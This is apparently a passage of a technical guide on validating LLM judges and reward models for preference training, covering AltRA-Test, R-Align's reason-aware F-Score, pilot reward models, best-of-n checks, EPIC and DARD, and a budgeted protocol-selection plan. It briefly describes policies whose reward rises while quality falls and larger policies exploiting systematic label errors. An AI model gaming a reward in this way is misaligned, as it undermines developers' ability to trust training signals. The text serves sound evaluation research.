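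The test requires annotators who label many of the same items, which is rare in preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels per item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures the change in disagreement among the three. By default, the judge passes if, with 95 percent confidence, disagreement increases by less than 10 percent. About 100 items were often enough. With the default prompt, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35 percent).

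Passing means little when human annotators hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2, or about 60 percent agreement when two-way choices are evenly split. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. On MultiPref, a text preference dataset with an alpha of 0.28, replacing one human label with Gemini-3.1 Pro's raised alpha to 0.33.

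Neither test helps much in ranking protocols for training. On tasks with discrete labels, Calderon and colleagues' measure for comparing judges ranked them almost the same way as ordinary accuracy did, with an average rank correlation of 0.92. They also prove that a judge that always gives the annotators' majority choice scores highest on this measure. If most annotators prefer longer answers, a judge that does the same gets full credit. Both papers evaluate labels rather than models trained on them, so there is no direct evidence that a judge passing either test will produce a better policy.

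### Checking the judge's reasons

A judge can also pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who froze during a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and a bulleted list of advice, and the other is clinical. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but gives the bulleted list as its reason. This choice still counts as correct in an agreement score, but a policy trained with such a judge might learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

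One study began with two judges that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. On one of these, a set of human preferences called HelpSteer3, Qwen3-14B matched 74.1 percent of the labels and RRM-32B, a specialized judge, matched 74.7 percent. But when each judge supplied the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy, the policy improved with Qwen3-14B and got worse with RRM-32B, even though the reward rose in both cases.

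To measure the difference, Lai and colleagues gave every test pair a reference explanation. HelpSteer3 includes comments from human annotators, and Gemini-3-Pro combined these into one explanation per pair. The other two datasets have only labels, so Gemini-3-Pro wrote an explanation of why the preferred answer was better. Gemini-3-Pro then identified the decisive points in each reference and checked whether each judge's reasoning mentioned them. Vague praise, such as calling an answer more detailed, did not count.

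The F-Score is the share of all pairs on which the judge gets both the verdict and the reasons right:

$$\text{F-Score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat l_i = l_i \ \text{and}\ v_i = 1\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $\hat l_i$ is the judge's verdict, $l_i$ is the reference label, and $v_i$ is 1 if the reasons match. Qwen3-14B's reasons did not match on 40.0 percent of the pairs it judged correctly, so its F-Score is its accuracy of 74.1 × 0.60, or 44.5. RRM-32B's reasons did not match on 59.0 percent, which gives it an F-Score of 30.6.

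The researchers then trained 8- and 14-billion-parameter judges in two ways. One method rewarded any correct verdict, while the other rewarded a correct verdict only if the reasons also matched. They used the judges to train Qwen3-8B policies with PPO. A policy received +1 when the judge preferred its answer to one from another model, and −1 otherwise, with a penalty for excessive length. The table shows each judge's scores on HelpSteer3 and its policy's average on eight benchmarks covering math, science, coding, instruction following and conversation. The policy averaged 53.9 before training.

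| Judge | Label accuracy | F-Score | Policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9 | 39.5 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9 | 40.4 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1 | 47.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1 | 44.5 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3 | 54.0 | 61.7 |
| RRM-32B | 74.7 | 30.6 | about 55 (inferred from the correlations) |

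Lai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.947 between F-Score on HelpSteer3 and the policy average, compared with 0.366 for label accuracy. These figures appear to come from the seven judges in the table. With so few judges, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.68 to 0.99 for F-Score and about −0.53 to 0.88 for label accuracy. On these data, label accuracy could be either useless or a good predictor.

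RRM-32B also accounts for much of the contrast. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.81 for label accuracy and falls to 0.90 for F-Score. F-Score keeps a clearer lead on the other two datasets, at 0.81 to 0.66 on RewardBench 2 and 0.92 to 0.65 on PPE-Preference, a set of human votes. But the remaining six judges are three versions each of two related models, so they are hardly six independent tests. F-Score was also wrong about one change, because training the 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone lowered its F-Score by 4.4 points while its policy did slightly better.

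Another weakness is that Gemini-3-Pro both wrote the reference explanations and checked the judges' reasons. A judge that reasons as Gemini does may score higher than one with different but equally valid reasons. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have several good justifications, but argue that strong models tend to agree on the decisive points. That agreement could also come from similar training. For the datasets without human comments, Gemini wrote a justification even if the label was wrong.

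Human annotators checked only 53 of Gemini's comparisons between an explanation and the reference, all from cases where Qwen3-14B had picked the right answer on HelpSteer3. Gemini's F1 score against their decisions was 0.90. If about 60 percent of those explanations really matched the reference, a program that approved every one would have an F1 score of 0.75 on the approvals, so 0.90 is good but less impressive than it sounds.

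*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) supports the general idea with a similar measure called rationale consistency, which separated frontier models from the other judges when label accuracy could not clearly do so. Training a judge on both measures and using it as the reward model improved creative writing results on the Arena Hard v2 benchmark by 7 percent.

The evidence from R-Align is indirect for a developer who only wants labels, because its judges supplied the reward themselves and no separate reward model learned from their verdicts. When a reward model is trained only on labels, two judges that give identical labels produce the same training data, even if their explanations differ. Bad reasons matter only because they suggest that the judge may be following a feature such as formatting, which would lead to different labels on other pairs. The developer can test for this directly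 with controlled pairs.

### Training on a small scale

A pilot reward model shows what a model learns from a protocol's labels. The developer labels the same few thousand pairs with each protocol, trains a reward model on each set of labels from the same checkpoint, and tests the models on held-out human labels. Training on 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 labels also shows how accuracy changes with more data. If accuracy is still rising at 4,000, the errors may be mostly random and more data could help. If it levels off early, the labels may contain a systematic error, although the reward model could also be too small or the human labels too noisy.

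The pilot can reveal a failure that doesn't show up in the judge's agreement score. But the pilot reward model's accuracy shouldn't be the deciding factor between two reasonable protocols, since Lee and colleagues got their better policy from the less accurate reward model. A developer who can sample from the policy can also measure harm-aware accuracy and the spread of the rewards with little extra effort.

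Best-of-n sampling tests how well a reward model chooses among new answers, rather than how well it ranks existing pairs. The SFT baseline generates 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward model trained on each protocol's labels picks one. People compare the two picks without knowing which reward model chose which. If both models pick the same answer, no comparison is needed. On math and coding tasks, a program can check the answers instead.

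This check catches bad answers that get high rewards if they appear among the samples. It can't reveal answers that only become common after training, and it doesn't test whether the rewards are useful to a reinforcement learning algorithm. It measures the final outcome for a developer who plans to deploy best-of-n, but it is mainly a screen for one who plans to use PPO, as the Llama-based reward models in *RewardBench 2* illustrate.

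A short policy run is the most direct test, but its length can change which judge looks better. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared policies trained with two judges of the same size that reasoned before answering, one used off the shelf and one trained for judging. The policy from the trained judge peaked at 803 on the paper's Elo-style quality scale but had fallen to 501 by step 460, when the policy from the off-the-shelf judge had reached 542. A run that stopped near the peak would have favored the trained judge. In a separate test with versions of one judge, the most accurate version did not necessarily give the best policy.

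People should therefore compare the policies at several points. A language model can make some of these comparisons if it comes from a different family than the judge and people check a sample of its verdicts. The judge that supplied the labels should not make them, since it would probably miss its own mistakes.

### Why developers seldom use reward distances

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis et al., 2020) also points out that when a trained policy is bad, the cause could be a bad reward or an algorithm that failed to optimize a good one. A good policy doesn't prove that the reward was right either. If a user prefers A to B to C and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B, the policy still chooses A, and the mistake appears only when A is unavailable.

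They proposed measuring the distance between a learned reward and the true one without training a policy. Their measure, EPIC, first removes differences that can't affect which policy is best. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two rewards over a chosen set of transitions, meaning steps from one state to the next:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. In simple simulated environments, it predicted how well policies would do.

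EPIC compares a learned reward with the true reward, but a developer working with language models usually has only preference labels. EPIC also adds little when a reward model scores complete answers. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that EPIC reduces to an ordinary correlation with the true reward when the reward depends only on the resulting state. A developer with trustworthy reference scores could compute such a correlation directly across the answers to each prompt.

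A small EPIC distance guarantees a limit on how much worse the resulting policy can be. But the limit grows in proportion to a factor $K$, which must be at least as large as the factor by which any transition becomes more common after training. If an answer appears once in 1,000 test samples and the trained policy always writes it, $K$ is at least 1,000. Many answers a language model could learn to write are far rarer than that, so the guarantee would be too loose to use.

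EPIC can also require rewards for transitions that could never occur. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward is unreliable on such transitions because its training data contained nothing similar. Their alternative, DARD, uses a model of the environment to limit the comparison to plausible transitions. It predicted policy performance better than EPIC in simulations of navigation and a robot arm. DARD solves a problem specific to EPIC, but a developer would still need a true reward for comparison.

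### Choosing between 76 and 78 percent

A developer might combine these checks as follows, with illustrative prices and results. Protocol A agrees with the human label on 76 percent of 1,000 existing pairs, and Protocol B agrees on 78 percent. The two protocols give different verdicts on 100 pairs, and the human label matches B's on 60 of them. B's agreement is 2 percentage points higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0 to 4 points.

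The developer has $5,000. A judge label costs $0.05, including a second query with the responses in reverse order, and a human comparison costs $1. A small reward model costs $50 to train, and a short policy run costs $500.

| Step | Work | New human labels | Cost | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both protocols judge 300 controlled pairs | 0 | $30 | ±5.7 points for each protocol's preference for length |
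| 2 | Both protocols label 4,000 pairs of baseline answers, and people label 300 pairs on which they differ | 300 | $700 | ±1.1 points for the difference in agreement |
| 3 | Three reward models per protocol, tested on the 1,000 existing pairs | 0 | $300 | About ±3 points for the difference in accuracy |
| 4 | People compare best-of-16 picks on 600 prompts where they differ | 600 | $600 | ±4 points for the win rate |
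| 5 | Two policy runs per protocol, then human comparisons | 1,000 | $3,000 | ±5 points for the win rate |

The full plan takes 1,900 human labels, six reward models and four policy runs. It costs $4,630 and leaves $370 for generating answers.

Step 2 needs few human labels because people label only the pairs on which the protocols differ. If the protocols differ on 10 percent of pairs, 300 labels chosen this way are as informative as labels on 3,000 random pairs. The margin in step 3 assumes that the reward models disagree on a fifth of the test pairs, and it doesn't include variation between training runs.

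In step 5, chance variation between runs matters more than the number of human comparisons. Suppose it shifts a policy's win rate by a standard deviation of 2 points. With two runs per protocol and 1,000 comparisons, the margin of error is 5 points, and the developer could reliably detect a true win rate about 7 points away from 50%. Unlimited comparisons would reduce the margin only to 3.9 points.

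A two-point difference in agreement probably won't produce an effect that large. In the earlier studies, each extra point of agreement came with a change in win rate of between −0.1 and +2.1 points, so two points might be worth anything from nothing to about four. Detecting a two-point effect with 80 percent power would take at least 16 policy runs per protocol, even with unlimited human comparisons. The plan is therefore more useful for finding a serious fault in one protocol than for ranking two sound ones, and the developer should fix a stopping rule in advance:

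- After step 3, reject a protocol if it picks the longer version in more than 60 percent of controlled pairs and its reward models also favor length. If both protocols fail, change the prompts and start again.
- After step 4, stop if the win rate is between 46 and 54 percent, and use the cheaper protocol. If they cost the same, use B.
- Also stop after step 4 if one protocol wins by more than that and has the higher agreement in step 2.
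- If the results conflict, run step 5. Choose the winner if the interval excludes 50 percent, and otherwise the cheaper protocol.

Suppose B picks the longer version in 58 percent of controlled pairs and A in 51 percent. B still has higher agreement in step 2, but people prefer A's best-of-16 picks 55 percent of the time. The results conflict, so the developer runs step 5. If A's policies then win 57 percent of comparisons, with an interval of 52 to 62, the developer chooses A. The rule allows a winner at either of two steps, so the chance of a false winner could be as high as about 10 percent instead of 5.

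### Are small pilots worth running?

Policy runs account for most of this plan's cost, and four runs are too few to separate similar protocols, so there is good reason to skip step 5 in most cases. The case for skipping the earlier steps is weaker, because they cost $1,630 together and can find faults large enough to show up despite the noise. Some failures in published experiments were that large. For example, one policy deteriorated with RRM-32B, and the problem was not visible in RRM-32B's label accuracy.

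Model size is a harder problem because a pilot with small models can overstate or understate the harm from label errors. Randomly flipping labels shrank score gaps faster in the smaller of Wu's two reward models, so the pilot could exaggerate the harm from random errors. It could also miss the most serious failure, because a larger policy might find ways to exploit a systematic error that a small one doesn't.

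Using a smaller model from the same lineage as the final policy removes one source of error, because lineage mattered so much in *RewardBench 2*. Running the pilot at two model sizes gives a rough check on the remaining sources. If the protocols rank differently at 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, the developer has no basis for predicting their order at 70 billion. If the order stays the same, the prediction is more plausible but still untested at full size, so people should also evaluate the full run at several checkpoints and be ready to stop it.
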